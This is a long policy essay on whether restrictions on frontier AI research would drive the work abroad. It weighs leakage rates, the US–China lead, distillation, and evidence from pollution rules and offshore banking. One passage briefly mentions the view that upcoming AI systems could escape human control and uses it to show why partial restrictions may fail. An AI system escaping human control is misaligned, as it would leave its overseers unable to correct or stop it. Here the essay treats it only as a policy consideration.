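The argument concerns American companies leaving the United States, and it depends on powers that few other governments have. Britain could not cut a departing laboratory off from the world's chip supply or from most global banks. To keep companies from leaving, a smaller country that restricted AI research would have to rely on the ordinary costs of moving and the value of its own market to them.

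The argument also doesn't cover new companies founded abroad. A start-up in Paris with European investors has no assets in the United States to freeze and no headquarters there to move, even if its founders trained in California. The US government could refuse it chips, but would then be treating an ally's company much as it treats Chinese ones. Established foreign rivals don't need to move anything either. The day after the June order, the Chinese laboratory Z.ai released a model that anyone could download and, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser, advertised it by promising access without borders.

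## The case that a restriction can work even if some research moves

Foreign laboratories such as Z.ai will continue their research whatever the United States does, and some of the restricted work may move abroad. A restriction can still reduce the total danger, depending on how much of the work reappears there, how soon, and how risky it is when it does.

### The break-even condition

Suppose a restriction stops H units of research at home, each carrying one unit of risk. If none of it reappears abroad, risk falls by H. If the leakage rate is L, then L × H units do reappear. Let h be the riskiness of a unit abroad relative to the same unit at home. The leaked work then adds hLH units of risk, so:

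net reduction in risk = H − hLH = H(1 − hL)

The restriction reduces risk as long as hL is below 1. It backfires only when L exceeds 1/h.

To take purely illustrative numbers, let H = 100, L = 0.3 and h = 2. Thirty units reappear abroad and carry 60 units of risk, so the restriction still removes 40. The benefit vanishes when h reaches 1/0.3, or about 3.3. If work abroad were five times as risky, the restriction would add 50 units of risk. The more work leaks, the less extra danger it takes to cancel the benefit:

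| Leakage rate | Relative riskiness abroad at which the benefit vanishes |
|---|---|
| 10% | 10 |
| 30% | 3.3 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 80% | 1.25 |
| 100% | 1 |

A single value of h can hide large differences in risk within the leaked work. In the earlier example of a 20 per cent leakage rate, a domestic company ran 12 of the extra units in foreign data centres and foreign rivals ran the other 8. Suppose the company's work is only 1.5 times as risky as before, because its home government can still question its managers, and the rivals' work is four times as risky. The company adds 18 units of risk and the rivals add 32, so the rivals account for most of the added risk although they do less than half of the leaked work.

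Nobody has measured h for AI. It would be above 1 if laboratories abroad had worse security or released models with less testing. ChinaTalk cites evidence that Chinese laboratories tend to rush their models out, while OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their most capable ones in-house for months. But h could be below 1 if a relocated team had so few chips that the same effort produced a less capable system.

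### What a delay is worth

Work that has to wait for new data centres may take years to resume abroad. In the bad case above, the restriction eventually adds 50 units of risk a year. If the work takes two years to move, the restriction first removes 100 units in each of those years, and the added risk does not cancel that gain until the end of the sixth year. This assumes that a unit of research is equally risky in every year. If systems become more dangerous as they improve, the added risk cancels the gain sooner.

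A delay is also worth more if people use it to prepare. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) give an example about access to finished models in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a report for the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. They estimated in August that Chinese organisations would be able to widely deploy a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos by the end of 2026. Restricting the American model would therefore give the United States about four months to strengthen its defences.

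Four months is short compared with the three years needed for one of the defences they recommend, a programme that would use AI to find and patch flaws in open-source software. They also estimate that AI's cyber capabilities double roughly every five months, so defenders would have to keep improving. If a Chinese developer published such a model's weights, anyone who could pay for the computing would have its capabilities permanently.

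### When a little relocated work is enough

The break-even formula adds up risk unit by unit, which is misleading if a single project could cause a catastrophe. If ten projects each have an independent 1 per cent chance of causing one, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 9.6 per cent. If a restriction stops all ten and three reappear abroad, each with twice the risk, the chance falls to about 5.9 per cent, close to the 40 per cent reduction that the formula predicts.

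If each project instead has a 40 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the overall chance is 99.4 per cent without the restriction. With the restriction, and three projects abroad at 80 per cent each, it is still 99.2 per cent. The leakage rate and relative risk are the same as before, but the restriction achieves almost nothing except delay.

People who think the next few systems could escape human control are therefore right to be alarmed by a 30 per cent leakage rate. On their view, a restriction has to cover nearly every capable developer or delay the work long enough to make it safer. The formula is more useful for misuse and accidents, where the harm rises with the amount of risky work.

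### Negative leakage in climate economics

The leakage rate can be negative, which means that a restriction at home also reduces activity abroad. With L = −0.1 and h = 2, stopping 100 units at home would remove 120 units of risk.

The idea comes from climate economics. In *Negative Leakage*, Baylis, Fullerton and Karney (2014) modelled two industries that draw on the same mobile resources. When a government taxes one industry's carbon, that industry's prices rise and consumers buy more from the other industry, whose emissions go up (leakage). But the taxed industry also replaces carbon with capital and other clean inputs, drawing them away from the untaxed industry, which shrinks and emits less. An earlier version of the paper concluded that this second effect could outweigh the first, so that emissions fall in both industries. Fullerton told the Illinois News Bureau that other researchers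 had overstated the danger of leakage because they missed this effect.

The result is theoretical, and it concerns a small tax increase, which is very different from a ban. In *Leakage, Welfare, and Cost-Effectiveness of Carbon Policy*, the same three economists also showed that whenever leakage is negative in their model, the tax makes people worse off before counting the benefit of lower emissions.

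AI has a partial equivalent. If a law stopped American laboratories from using their chips for automated AI research, the laboratories could use them to serve customers or study safety instead, as Fist and colleagues recommend. Foreign developers would not get those chips, which would prevent some leakage. But research abroad would shrink only if American companies also took chips that foreign laboratories would otherwise have used.

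### Followers without a leader to copy

ChinaTalk argues that an American slowdown would also slow Chinese developers because they draw on knowledge from American laboratories. Its December 2026 analysis compares Chinese laboratories to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind the leader. A follower can train its models on the outputs of leading ones (distillation), adopt methods that someone else has paid to test, or wait a few months to buy specialised training data at a lower price.

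Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives examples of how quickly knowledge spreads even without distillation. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. After OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1, several laboratories followed with their own. Knowing that something can be done may be part of what helps others do it.

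How much help followers would lose depends on the restriction. If American laboratories delayed releasing their models, followers would almost immediately lack new ones to copy. If the laboratories stopped development altogether, Chinese developers could keep learning from models already on the market until they approached the level at which the Americans had stopped.

### How large the American lead is

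Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Epoch dates models by their public release, so ChinaTalk adds about two months to account for systems that American companies have not released.

IFP estimated what the gap would be without copying. ChinaTalk reports that IFP started from the American laboratories' 16-fold advantage in compute, which past trends suggest should produce a lead of about 13 months. IFP then estimated, partly from DeepSeek's distillation experiments, that copying cuts that lead by 6.5 months.

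Sixteen times as much compute is four doublings, so each doubling corresponds to a little over three months. Two doublings therefore correspond to 6.5 months, which is why 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* likens distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. By the same arithmetic, American laboratories that gave up half their compute would lose only about three months of their lead.

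Other estimates point the same way. *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, in the Hindustan Times, quotes an estimate from Saif Khan, who co-wrote the August IFP report. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, in Tom's Hardware, gives a lower one.

| Estimate | Gap with copying | Gap without distillation | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFP, as reported by ChinaTalk | 6.5 months | 13 months | 16-fold compute advantage and distillation experiments |
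| Fist and colleagues | About 8 months | About 15 months | Historical gap plus an American industry estimate |
| Khan, in Hindustan Times | 3 to 6 months | Almost double | His own estimate |
| Tom's Hardware | 3 to 6 months | Up to 9 months | Reports on tighter controls |

These are not four independent confirmations. IFP published two of them, and Khan helped write one of those. The industry estimate comes from companies that want the government to act against distillation.

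The experimental evidence is limited too. Hindustan Times describes a small DeepSeek model whose score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent after it trained on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's own strongest model. This shows that distillation can work very well for a small model, but not how much distilling American models has improved Chinese laboratories' best models.

Some researchers think Chinese companies owe less to distillation than IFP estimates. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, writes that developers mostly use distilled data to prepare a model for reinforcement learning, where it practises on problems with checkable answers. He attributes the big gains to reinforcement learning. He also thinks Chinese companies could hire experts at home to write the data, and distil mainly because it is cheaper. Interconnects' *How much does distillation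 really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls the effect of the distillation campaigns that Anthropic disclosed "very mixed".

A partial test is under way. American companies tightened their defences against distillation this autumn, and in November Washington restricted the overseas data centres that Chinese developers rent. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, which may slip to the first quarter of 2027 or later. A person familiar with its rival Moonshot said the time between that company's major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas computing. The delays suggest that Chinese developers depend on foreign inputs. But the two measures came so close together that their effects are hard to separate, and only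 the first, which deprives developers of models to copy, bears on ChinaTalk's argument.

Copying may also be hardest to stop in coding, the area most relevant to automated AI research. American companies can hide a model's reasoning, but a customer who uses the model to write software can still see which files it edits and which tests it runs. ChinaTalk notes that Chinese developers can train on those actions and check the resulting code themselves. In February Anthropic disclosed that Chinese developers had roughly 16 million exchanges with its models, about 13 million of them in a campaign focused on this kind of coding.

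### How much slowing the lead would allow

Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead, because after that Chinese projects would overtake them. How soon that happens depends on whether those projects slow down too. Suppose American laboratories have a seven-month lead and work at half speed for a year. If Chinese laboratories keep their usual pace, the lead shrinks to one month. If they slow by a quarter because the leader has slowed, the lead shrinks to four months. These speeds are illustrative, and nobody knows how Chinese laboratories would respond.

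As scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the measured gap usually means how long ago the leaders reached the followers' present level. That is not quite the number this calculation needs either, because a government considering a pause has to forecast how long the followers will take to reach the leaders' present level.

A larger lead might not settle the argument over whether to slow down. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian writes that she asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could slow down, and none had a clear answer. Without a clear answer, politicians can always ask for a bigger lead first. ChinaTalk's estimates make a modest American slowdown look less risky than critics suggest, but they do not support an open-ended halt, because even a slower follower would eventually catch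 up.

### Where the three views disagree

The disagreement between those who expect the work to move, those who think it cannot easily leave, and those who would accept some leakage turns largely on five questions:

- How mobile are the inputs? Koonin stresses that AI laboratories have few ties to any country, while Redwood Research stresses the chips and data centres they would leave behind.
- Would researchers follow the work, and would they find enough compute abroad to continue it?
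- Does a destination exist, and would it stay permissive long enough for the move to pay off?
- How far can governments reach? Control over chips can lower the leakage rate, and authority over a company's foreign operations can make the work that does move less dangerous.
- Does automation change the answer? If AI systems do most of the research, fewer people have to emigrate, but the work still needs chips, and a small team abroad might accomplish much more than it could today.

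## Pollution rules and the relocation of industry

Economists have studied the links between trade and pollution since the 1970s. Whether strict pollution rules drive factories abroad became a public dispute in the early 1990s, when the North American Free Trade Agreement put firms in the United States and Canada into direct competition with firms in Mexico, where the rules were laxer. Critics predicted that polluting industries would move to Mexico, harming its environment and taking jobs from Americans.

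Taylor (2004), in *Unbundling the Pollution Haven Hypothesis*, points out that researchers testing for pollution havens sometimes confused two claims. A pollution haven effect exists if tightening a country's rules reduces its exports of dirty goods or increases its imports of them. The pollution haven hypothesis predicts that when trade barriers fall, dirty industries will shift from countries with strict rules to countries with lax ones. The hypothesis is true only if the effect is strong, but the effect can exist even if the hypothesis is false, because rules are only one of the things that affect where factories are built. Copeland, Shapiro and Taylor (2021), in *Globalization and the Environment*, give the example of a strict country with plenty of capital, which dirty industries need. Tightening its rules further would push some production abroad, yet freer trade could still bring more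 dirty production in.

The objection that AI restrictions would drive research abroad has the same two versions. A restriction might push some research abroad while most of it stays, or laboratories might settle wherever the rules are loosest. The pollution evidence supports the first version much better than the second.

Copeland and colleagues find little evidence that pollution rules drive industry abroad on a large scale. The fear is reasonable, because the world's five dirtiest industries trade about 22 per cent of their output internationally, against 5 per cent for the five cleanest. One study that Copeland and colleagues review, by Arik Levinson, breaks down the change in air pollution from American factories between 1987 and 2001. Output grew by 24 per cent while pollution fell by about 25 per cent. If factories had kept making the same mix of goods in the same way, pollution would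 have grown with output, so there is a gap of 49 percentage points to explain. A shift towards cleaner industries explains 13 of them, and imports account for only about four of those 13. The other 36 came from changes within industries, probably in large part from cleaner methods, although some firms may have moved the dirtiest stages of their production abroad.

The evidence for the weaker claim is better. Another study in the review found that the tighter air-quality standards Canada introduced in the 2000s cut the export revenue of the average firm that kept exporting by about 20 per cent.

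### Which industries can move

Early studies found almost no effect of pollution rules on trade. Ederington, Levinson and Minier, in *Footloose and Pollution-Free*, tested several explanations on 382 American manufacturing industries between 1978 and 1992. They used American data because no other country had recorded what its manufacturers spent on pollution control for long enough. Their regression looks like this:

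net imports = industry effect + year effect + b₁ × environmental cost + b₂ × tariff + b₃ × human capital + b₄ × physical capital + error

Net imports are imports minus exports, divided by the industry's total shipments. Environmental cost is the industry's spending on running its pollution controls, divided by its spending on materials. The industry and year effects remove fixed differences between industries and changes that affected all of them at once, so b₁ shows whether an industry's net imports rose when its environmental costs rose relative to other industries'.

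For all trade together, b₁ is 0.20 with a standard error of 0.27, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the estimate is correct, a 20 per cent increase in an industry's environmental costs raises its net imports by less than 1 per cent.

The result changes when they separate trade by partner. For trade with members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, the coefficient b₁ is slightly negative and still insignificant. For trade with the rest of the world, it is 0.25 and significant, and the proportional effect is about five times as large as for all trade. One explanation they offer is that firms expected other rich countries to match American rules soon, which would have made moving there pointless. A second test, which sorts countries by an index of how strict their rules are, gives weaker support. The coefficient for lax countries is 0.11 with a standard error of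 0.07, so it could easily be due to chance.

They then asked whether footloose industries respond more. They measured what it costs to ship an industry's products, how much its buildings and other structures are worth relative to its sales, and how tightly its factories cluster within the United States. In the regression, they multiplied each measure by environmental cost. A negative coefficient on the resulting term means that the harder an industry is to move, the less its trade responds to the rules.

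Shipping costs and plant costs each had a significant negative coefficient when tested alone, and clustering did not. With all three in the regression together, only plant costs stayed significant. In the version with plant costs alone, the response of net imports to a one-point rise in environmental cost is:

response = 2.12 − 5.47 × plant cost

The average industry has about 24 cents of structures for each dollar of yearly shipments, so its response is 2.12 − 5.47 × 0.237, or about 0.8 points. An industry one standard deviation above the average has about 38 cents, and its response is close to zero.

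The version with all three measures gives a similar spread:

| Type of industry | Rise in net imports when environmental cost rises by one point | Per cent change in net imports for each 1 per cent rise in environmental cost |
|---|---|---|
| Least mobile fifth on all three measures | 0.2 points | 0.04 |
| Median on all three | 0.96 points | about 0.2 |
| Most mobile fifth on all three | 1.5 points | 0.32 |

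(The paper's text calls these changes decreases, but its coefficients imply increases.)

The weak result for clustering may come from a poor measure. Factories can cluster because each gains from being near the others, or because they all need the same local resource, and the index does not distinguish between these causes. Ederington and colleagues acknowledge that an industry concentrated in one part of the United States may still be able to move abroad.

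They also expected the industries with the highest pollution-control costs to react most to stricter rules. If anything, those industries reacted less, though the estimate is significant only at the 10 per cent level. The difference almost vanished when the regression included the mobility measures, which suggests that the dirtiest industries respond weakly because they are hard to move. Cement, flat glass and pulp mills have some of the highest plant costs in the data, and book and magazine publishing some of the lowest. Copeland and colleagues note that dirty industries rely more on energy and capital than services do, so polluting equipment is often expensive to rebuild elsewhere.

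### Why earlier studies missed the effect

Levinson and Taylor (2008), in *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect*, blame the methods of the earlier studies. (This is a small field. The Taylor here also wrote the definitions above and co-wrote the review.)

Unobserved differences between countries can hide the effect of pollution rules on trade. The United States tended to import pollution-intensive goods from Canada, which had strict rules but probably an advantage in natural resources, and cleaner, labour-intensive goods from Mexico, where rules were laxer. Trade data from a single period therefore seem to show that lax rules do not attract dirty industry. Changes in foreign rules can also hide the effect. If Mexico tightens its rules, some dirty production stays in the United States instead of moving abroad. This raises American industry's average pollution-control costs and lowers imports,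 so high costs appear to go with low imports.

The subtlest problem is that when an industry leaves, the sector's average cost changes. Suppose a sector contains two industries of equal size, one spending 8 per cent of its value added on pollution control and the other 2 per cent, for an average of 5. New rules double both industries' costs, and the dirtier one closes because imports are now cheaper. That leaves only the cleaner industry, which spends 4 per cent. Sector-wide data would show imports rising while average pollution-control costs fell, which could wrongly suggest that the rules did not cause the rise in imports.

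Levinson and Taylor followed about 130 sectors from 1977 to 1986. To get around the last two problems, they predicted each sector's costs from incomes and other industries' pollution in the states where it was located in 1977. The sector had little control over these conditions, which affect how strict a state's rules are but should not otherwise affect the sector's trade.

| | Mexico | Canada |
|---|---|---|
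| Rise in net imports per one-point rise in pollution costs, comparing each sector with itself over time | 0.06 points | 0.53 points |
| The same, using predicted costs | 0.14 points | 0.79 points |
| Extra net imports for the average sector, using predicted costs | $14 million | $79 million |
| Growth in the average sector's two-way trade | $154 million | $601 million |

Pollution costs therefore explain an amount equal to roughly 10 per cent of the growth in trade. The effect could be much larger in the 20 sectors where costs rose most, by 2.7 points on average. Even the lower estimates imply an extra $302 million a year in net imports from Canada for each of these sectors, about half the growth in their trade with that country. Levinson and Taylor warn, however, that extending an average estimate this far may be inaccurate. Their method also fails a standard statistical check on whether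 the predictors are valid. The estimates stay positive in all seven alternative versions they report, but vary widely in size.

The Canadian result is hard to reconcile with Ederington and colleagues' finding of no effect on trade with rich countries. If the Canadian result is right, production displaced by a strict rule may move to a capable neighbour with rules of its own, even if those rules aren't especially lax.

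Neither study can show who did the extra production. Net imports rise just as much whether an American company opens a factory in Mexico or loses its customers to a Mexican competitor. The estimates therefore combine the industrial equivalents of AI research flight and replacement by rivals, and trade figures alone cannot separate the two.

### The lead standard and battery recycling

The clearest case of displacement began in January 2009, when the United States cut the amount of lead it allowed in the air from 1.5 to 0.15 micrograms per cubic metre. Mexico's limit stayed at 1.5. Most of the American plants that exceeded the new limit recycled car batteries and other lead-acid batteries. Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen (2021) traced the effects in both countries in *North-South Displacement Effects of Environmental Regulation*.

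Air monitors within two miles of American plants that emitted lead showed that, where the new limit was binding, lead fell by 0.242 micrograms relative to places that already met it, or 44 per cent of its earlier level. Exports of used batteries to Mexico were roughly flat from 2005 to 2008, but began to rise between May and August 2009 and had quadrupled by the end of 2014.

Value added at Mexican recycling plants grew by 62 per cent between 2003 and 2008 and by 243 per cent over the next five years. In comparable Mexican metal industries, it grew by 78 per cent in the first period and fell by 2 per cent in the second, so a general boom cannot explain the faster growth in recycling.

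The last step compared babies born to mothers living within two miles of a Mexican recycling plant with those born two to four miles away. The share with low birthweight rose by 2 percentage points near the plants, from a base of 9.5 per cent. In health ministry hospitals, which mostly serve poorer families, it rose by 4.8 points from 12.8 per cent. The harm was already visible in 2009.

A fairly small cost seems to have caused this shift. One estimate put the cost of meeting the new standard at $9.6 million a year for 14 American plants, or less than $700,000 each. Tanaka and colleagues think the case may be unusual, because pollution control is expensive for this industry while its raw material and product are both easy to transport. Mexico also already had recycling plants, so American firms could send batteries there without moving a factory, which probably explains why the change took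 only months.

Even so, most of the industry stayed. American output of recycled lead fell by 13 per cent between 2007 and 2014, and ten of the 15 plants operating in 2007 were still open in 2014. In 2009 Johnson Controls, a car-parts maker that had built a recycling plant in Mexico in 2004, announced a new one in South Carolina, the first in the United States for 20 years.

The study does not show whether the standard did more good than harm. The work that moved to Mexico was probably riskier there, because Mexico allowed ten times as much lead in the air, but Tanaka and colleagues did not measure the health gains around the American plants. Without that measurement and yearly output figures for the Mexican plants, nobody can calculate the leakage rate or the net change in harm.

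### Carbon prices, acquisitions and new plants

The European Union's Emissions Trading System, which makes factories and power stations hold a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, looks like a much larger test of leakage. Copeland and colleagues report that several studies found little or no sign that the system had large effects on covered firms' net exports.

These findings are reassuring about the policy Europe had, but they provide little evidence of how firms would respond to a high carbon price that they had to pay in full. Most of the data come from years when permits were cheap. The EU also gave many free permits to industries that it thought might leave, which reduced what they could save by going.

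Irfan Saleem and Giray Gozgor found the same unevenness in their study of trade between South Asia and the OECD, which they describe in a February 2026 ProMarket article on the theory behind Europe's new carbon charges on imports. Some of South Asia's pollution-intensive exports had grown, as they would if dirty industry were moving there, but the link with regulation was weak under closer testing. Other forces, such as changes in demand, explained at least as much of the growth. They add that where plants are hard to move, a strict rule can reduce output at home, delay investment or increase imports without causing any relocation.

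Trade figures cannot show whether companies move abroad, but investment figures come closer. *Environmental regulation and FDI* (Carril-Caccia, Cuadros and Milgram Baleix, 2026) covers 79,696 foreign investments in manufacturing from 75 countries between 2003 and 2018. It separates purchases of existing foreign companies from the building of new plants, and measures each country's strictness by how business executives rated its rules and their enforcement.

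Stricter rules at home had no significant effect on the total number of investments or on the number of new plants. A 10 per cent rise in strictness did seem to increase acquisitions by about 3 per cent, though this result is significant only at the 10 per cent level. Carril-Caccia and colleagues suggest that acquiring a business is an easier way to avoid the rules than building a plant, because it is faster, wastes less money if the plan fails, and may include an old plant exempt from the host country's newer rules.

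The response was stronger than average among companies in dirty industries. When rich countries tightened their rules by 10 per cent, these companies made about 16 per cent more acquisitions in poorer countries and built about 7.5 per cent more new plants there, although the second figure is again significant only at the 10 per cent level. For the United States, this would mean about six extra acquisitions and five extra plants, compared with averages of 36 and 72. The laxest of the poorer countries did not attract significantly more of this investment than the others.

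These counts of deals don't show what happened at home. A company that buys a factory in Brazil may close one in Ohio or keep both.

### Where the comparison with AI holds and fails

Six conditions govern how much AI research would move. These studies test fixed plant most directly, and it limited movement the most. They also cover the gain from moving, which was usually small. Shipping costs are a rough stand-in for access to home customers. The difference between rich and poor trading partners is evidence of the need for a suitable host, as is the battery case, where American firms could legally send their waste only to Canada and Mexico. The evidence on nearby people and suppliers is weak because the clustering index is a poor measure. None of the studies involves a home government that tried to stop the work from leaving.

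By these measures, a frontier laboratory is only partly footloose. It can serve customers over the internet from almost anywhere, so its shipping costs are close to zero, but its data centres give it high plant costs, like those of a cement company. Saleem and Gozgor mention technology companies as an example of footloose business. That fits a firm whose main asset is its programmers, but it is doubtful for one that needs enormous numbers of chips. If plant costs matter as much in AI as they did in manufacturing, a laboratory's existing data centres would keep much of its work in place at first. This effect would weaken faster than it does for cement, because a kiln lasts for decades and AI companies install new chips every year.

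Battery recycling shows that work can move abroad even when plants do not. The recyclers needed only spare capacity in someone else's plant and cheap transport for the material. A laboratory that copied its model weights to a rented foreign data centre would be doing much the same. Buying a foreign company that already had a data centre would resemble the acquisitions that Carril-Caccia and colleagues found.

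The comparison fails because the rules demand different things. Nearly all of these pollution rules let a factory keep operating if it paid for filters or permits, and in the American data this expense averaged about 1 per cent of the cost of materials. Most factories could pay it and stay. The waiting period that Amodei proposes is a roughly similar burden, though, since a company can obey it and still do the research later.

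A ban on AI research differs from pollution rules because a laboratory cannot pay to comply with it and continue the forbidden work. The gain from moving would be the whole value of that work, and the laboratory would have no equivalent of the cleaner methods that seem to have done most to reduce American factory pollution. The low leakage in most of these studies is therefore fair evidence about mild AI rules, but it probably understates how hard companies would try to move if a government banned the research.

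## Offshore banking and shadow banking

The best evidence that a restricted activity can leave a country quickly comes from finance. A cement company has to build or buy a kiln abroad to escape a pollution rule, while a bank may only have to record a deposit in the books of a different office, and the depositor notices only a better interest rate. Because money costs almost nothing to move and banks hold accounts with one another all over the world, even a rule that costs a bank half a percentage point can be worth avoiding.

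A bank can book business in another country, which is called offshore banking. It can also keep the business in the same country but move it to a company that the law does not treat as a bank, which is one form of shadow banking.

### How dollar deposits moved to London

From 1933 a Federal Reserve rule called Regulation Q stopped American banks from paying interest on current accounts and capped what they could pay on savings and other time deposits. It did not cover dollar deposits at banks outside the United States, which bankers came to call Eurodollars. (The name has nothing to do with the euro, which came decades later.)

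Suppose a Swiss exporter has $1 million in a New York bank and moves it to a London bank that pays more. The London bank has its own account in New York, so the $1 million passes from one New York account to another, and the London bank now owes the exporter $1 million. The dollars never leave the American banking system. But the exporter's deposit is now a debt of a bank in London, where neither the interest ceiling nor American reserve requirements apply. (Reserve requirements oblige a bank to keep part of its deposits idle.)

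Midland Bank, a large British bank, was doing this by the middle of 1955. According to the St. Louis Fed (2022), Midland paid 1.875 per cent for 30-day dollar deposits, more than Regulation Q allowed American banks to pay. It sold the dollars for sterling and agreed to buy them back later at a premium of 2.125 per cent. The sterling therefore cost Midland 4 per cent in total, when the Bank of England's lending rate was 4.5 per cent.

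Other countries could have hosted the Eurodollar market. According to *Banking and Eurodollars in Italy in the 1950s* (2022), Italian banks also built up dollar deposits, because foreigners' deposits in foreign currency were exempt from Italian reserve requirements. But London kept most of the business, which Schenk's *The Origins of the Eurodollar Market in London* attributes mainly to British regulation. Walter Wriston, who ran Citibank, recalls in *Dumb Networks and Smart Capital* (2007) that the Bank of England restricted dealings in sterling but left the dollar market alone. Citibank was one of the American banks that profited from this policy.

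In the 1960s the US government gave borrowers another reason to use London. To stop dollars flowing abroad, it taxed Americans' purchases of foreign securities from 1963, asked banks to limit their foreign lending from 1965, and restricted companies' investment abroad from 1968. Foreign borrowers and American multinationals instead borrowed dollars already held in London, which these controls did not cover. American banks opened branches there to keep these customers.

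The Eurodollar market grew to hundreds of billions of dollars by the end of the 1970s, though the available figures for its growth measure different things. *Eurodollars A Working Survey*, written in 1969, cites a Bank of England estimate that banks in Britain owed foreigners about £1.3 billion ($3.6 billion) in foreign currencies in 1964. By the end of July 1969, American banks alone had borrowed $14.6 billion of Eurodollars. Market interest rates had risen well above the Regulation Q ceiling, so depositors were withdrawing their money and the banks were borrowing dollars back through London.

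A single deposit could move offshore in a day, but the offshore market took more than a decade to become large. It grew fastest when the gain from moving was greatest. Regulation Q resembled an AI ban more closely than most pollution rules do, because a bank could not pay a fee for permission to offer depositors the market rate.

### How Washington won some of the business back

Later in 1969 the Federal Reserve imposed a reserve requirement on banks' additional borrowing from their foreign branches. It could do this because the dollars were returning to banks that it supervised. Controlling the rest of the market required help from other governments, but governments tried and failed to agree on common controls in the 1970s.

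In 1981 the Federal Reserve allowed International Banking Facilities. These are separate sets of books that banks in the United States use to take deposits from foreigners and lend to them, free of reserve requirements and interest ceilings. Much of their early business came from branches in the Bahamas and the Cayman Islands, offshore centres where low taxes and light rules attract foreign business. Many of these branches were little more than ledgers kept by staff in New York, so banks could easily move business out of the United States and back again.

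The US government recovered these deposits by exempting foreign customers from the rule, and by 1986 it had also removed the ceilings on savings accounts. A government that restricted AI research because the research was dangerous could not lift its restrictions in the same way without abandoning its aim. It could perhaps license some of the research at home under close supervision, if it thought the same research would otherwise be done abroad without any.

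The Eurodollar market also weakens Koonin's contrast between banks and AI laboratories. American banks had the charters, deposit insurance and central-bank access that he stresses, yet they still moved a great deal of business to London. They kept all three because the parent banks stayed in the United States.

### Shadow banking at home

Banking rules also depend on what kind of company is being regulated. Under the first Basel agreement of 1988, a bank needed capital equal to at least 8 per cent of its risk-weighted assets. Capital is mainly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Under risk-weighting, safer assets count at less than their full value, but an ordinary company loan counts in full. A bank with $100 million of such loans therefore needed $8 million of capital.

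Before 2008 a bank could reduce this requirement by selling the loans to a separate company, often called a conduit. The conduit paid for them by issuing commercial paper, which is debt that investors have to renew every few weeks or months. Investors bought the paper because the bank promised to lend the conduit the money if they stopped renewing it. From 2004 American regulators counted only a tenth of a short-term promise of this kind:

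| | Loans on the bank's books | Loans in a conduit |
|---|---|---|
| Company loans | $100 million | $100 million |
| Amount that counts towards the bank's risk-weighted assets | $100 million | $10 million |
| Capital required at 8 per cent | $8 million | $0.8 million |
| Who provides the money if investors withdraw | The bank | The bank, under its promise |

The borrowers, loans and managers could all stay the same. If the loans then lost $4 million and the bank had to take them back, the original $8 million of capital would cover the loss, but the $0.8 million would not. In 2007, investors stopped renewing the commercial paper of many conduits, and banks had to support those conduits. Houston, Lin and Ma (2012), in *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows*, cite conduits as a kind of regulatory arbitrage that increased banks' effective leverage, meaning their borrowing relative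 to their capital.

Tighter rules after the crisis moved other lending out of banks. Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2018), in *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks*, studied American home loans between 2007 and 2015, when shadow banks nearly doubled their share of new mortgages. They compared local markets before and after four increases in the burden on traditional banks, including higher capital requirements and a wave of mortgage lawsuits. Traditional banks lent less where these burdens affected them most, and shadow banks filled part of the gap.

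Buchak and colleagues then used a model of the mortgage market to separate the effects of regulation and technology, since online lenders were growing at the same time. They attribute about 60 per cent of shadow banks' growth to regulation and about 30 per cent to technology. Their estimates in an earlier draft were up to 55 per cent and 35 per cent, as Chicago Booth's *What's Driving the Growth in 'Shadow Banking'* reported, so the split depends somewhat on how they built the model.

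The 60 per cent is the share of shadow banks' growth that is due to regulation, which is different from the leakage rate, the share of traditional banks' lost lending that moves to shadow banks. Suppose shadow banks lend an extra $50 billion, and $30 billion of that, or 60 per cent, is due to regulation. If the rules made traditional banks cut their lending by $100 billion, the leakage rate is 30 per cent. If they cut it by $40 billion, the rate is 75 per cent.

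The new lenders also remained dependent on the government. According to Chicago Booth, the online lenders rely almost entirely on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy and guarantee American mortgages. The government could therefore influence these lenders through which mortgages the two companies accept, even without supervising the lenders as banks.

### How much bank regulation leaks

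Britain provides an unusually direct measurement of leakage. Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek (2014), in *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?*, examined 1998 to 2007, when the British regulator set a separate capital requirement for each bank it supervised. The requirements averaged 10.8 per cent and ranged from 8 to 23 per cent. They applied to 48 British-owned banks and 56 British subsidiaries of foreign banks, but not to 173 branches of foreign banks. A subsidiary is a separate company under local rules, but a branch is legally part of its parent and follows its parent's home-country rules, which typically required 8 per cent.

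The regulator set banks' capital requirements mainly according to how they organised their systems and reporting, and paid little attention to how fast their lending was growing. So when a bank's lending fell after its requirement rose, the higher requirement was probably the cause. Aiyar and colleagues estimate that raising a bank's requirement by a tenth, for instance from 10 to 11 per cent, cut its lending by about 7 per cent.

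The branches reacted in the opposite direction. For every 1 per cent by which regulated banks reduced their lending, branches increased theirs by about 3 per cent. But the average branch lent only £630 million, against £9.5 billion for the average regulated bank. For all the banks together, the sums are:

- cut by regulated banks: 1% × 104 × £9.5 billion ≈ £9.9 billion
- increase by branches: 3% × 173 × £0.63 billion ≈ £3.3 billion
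- leakage rate: 3.3 ÷ 9.9 ≈ 33 per cent

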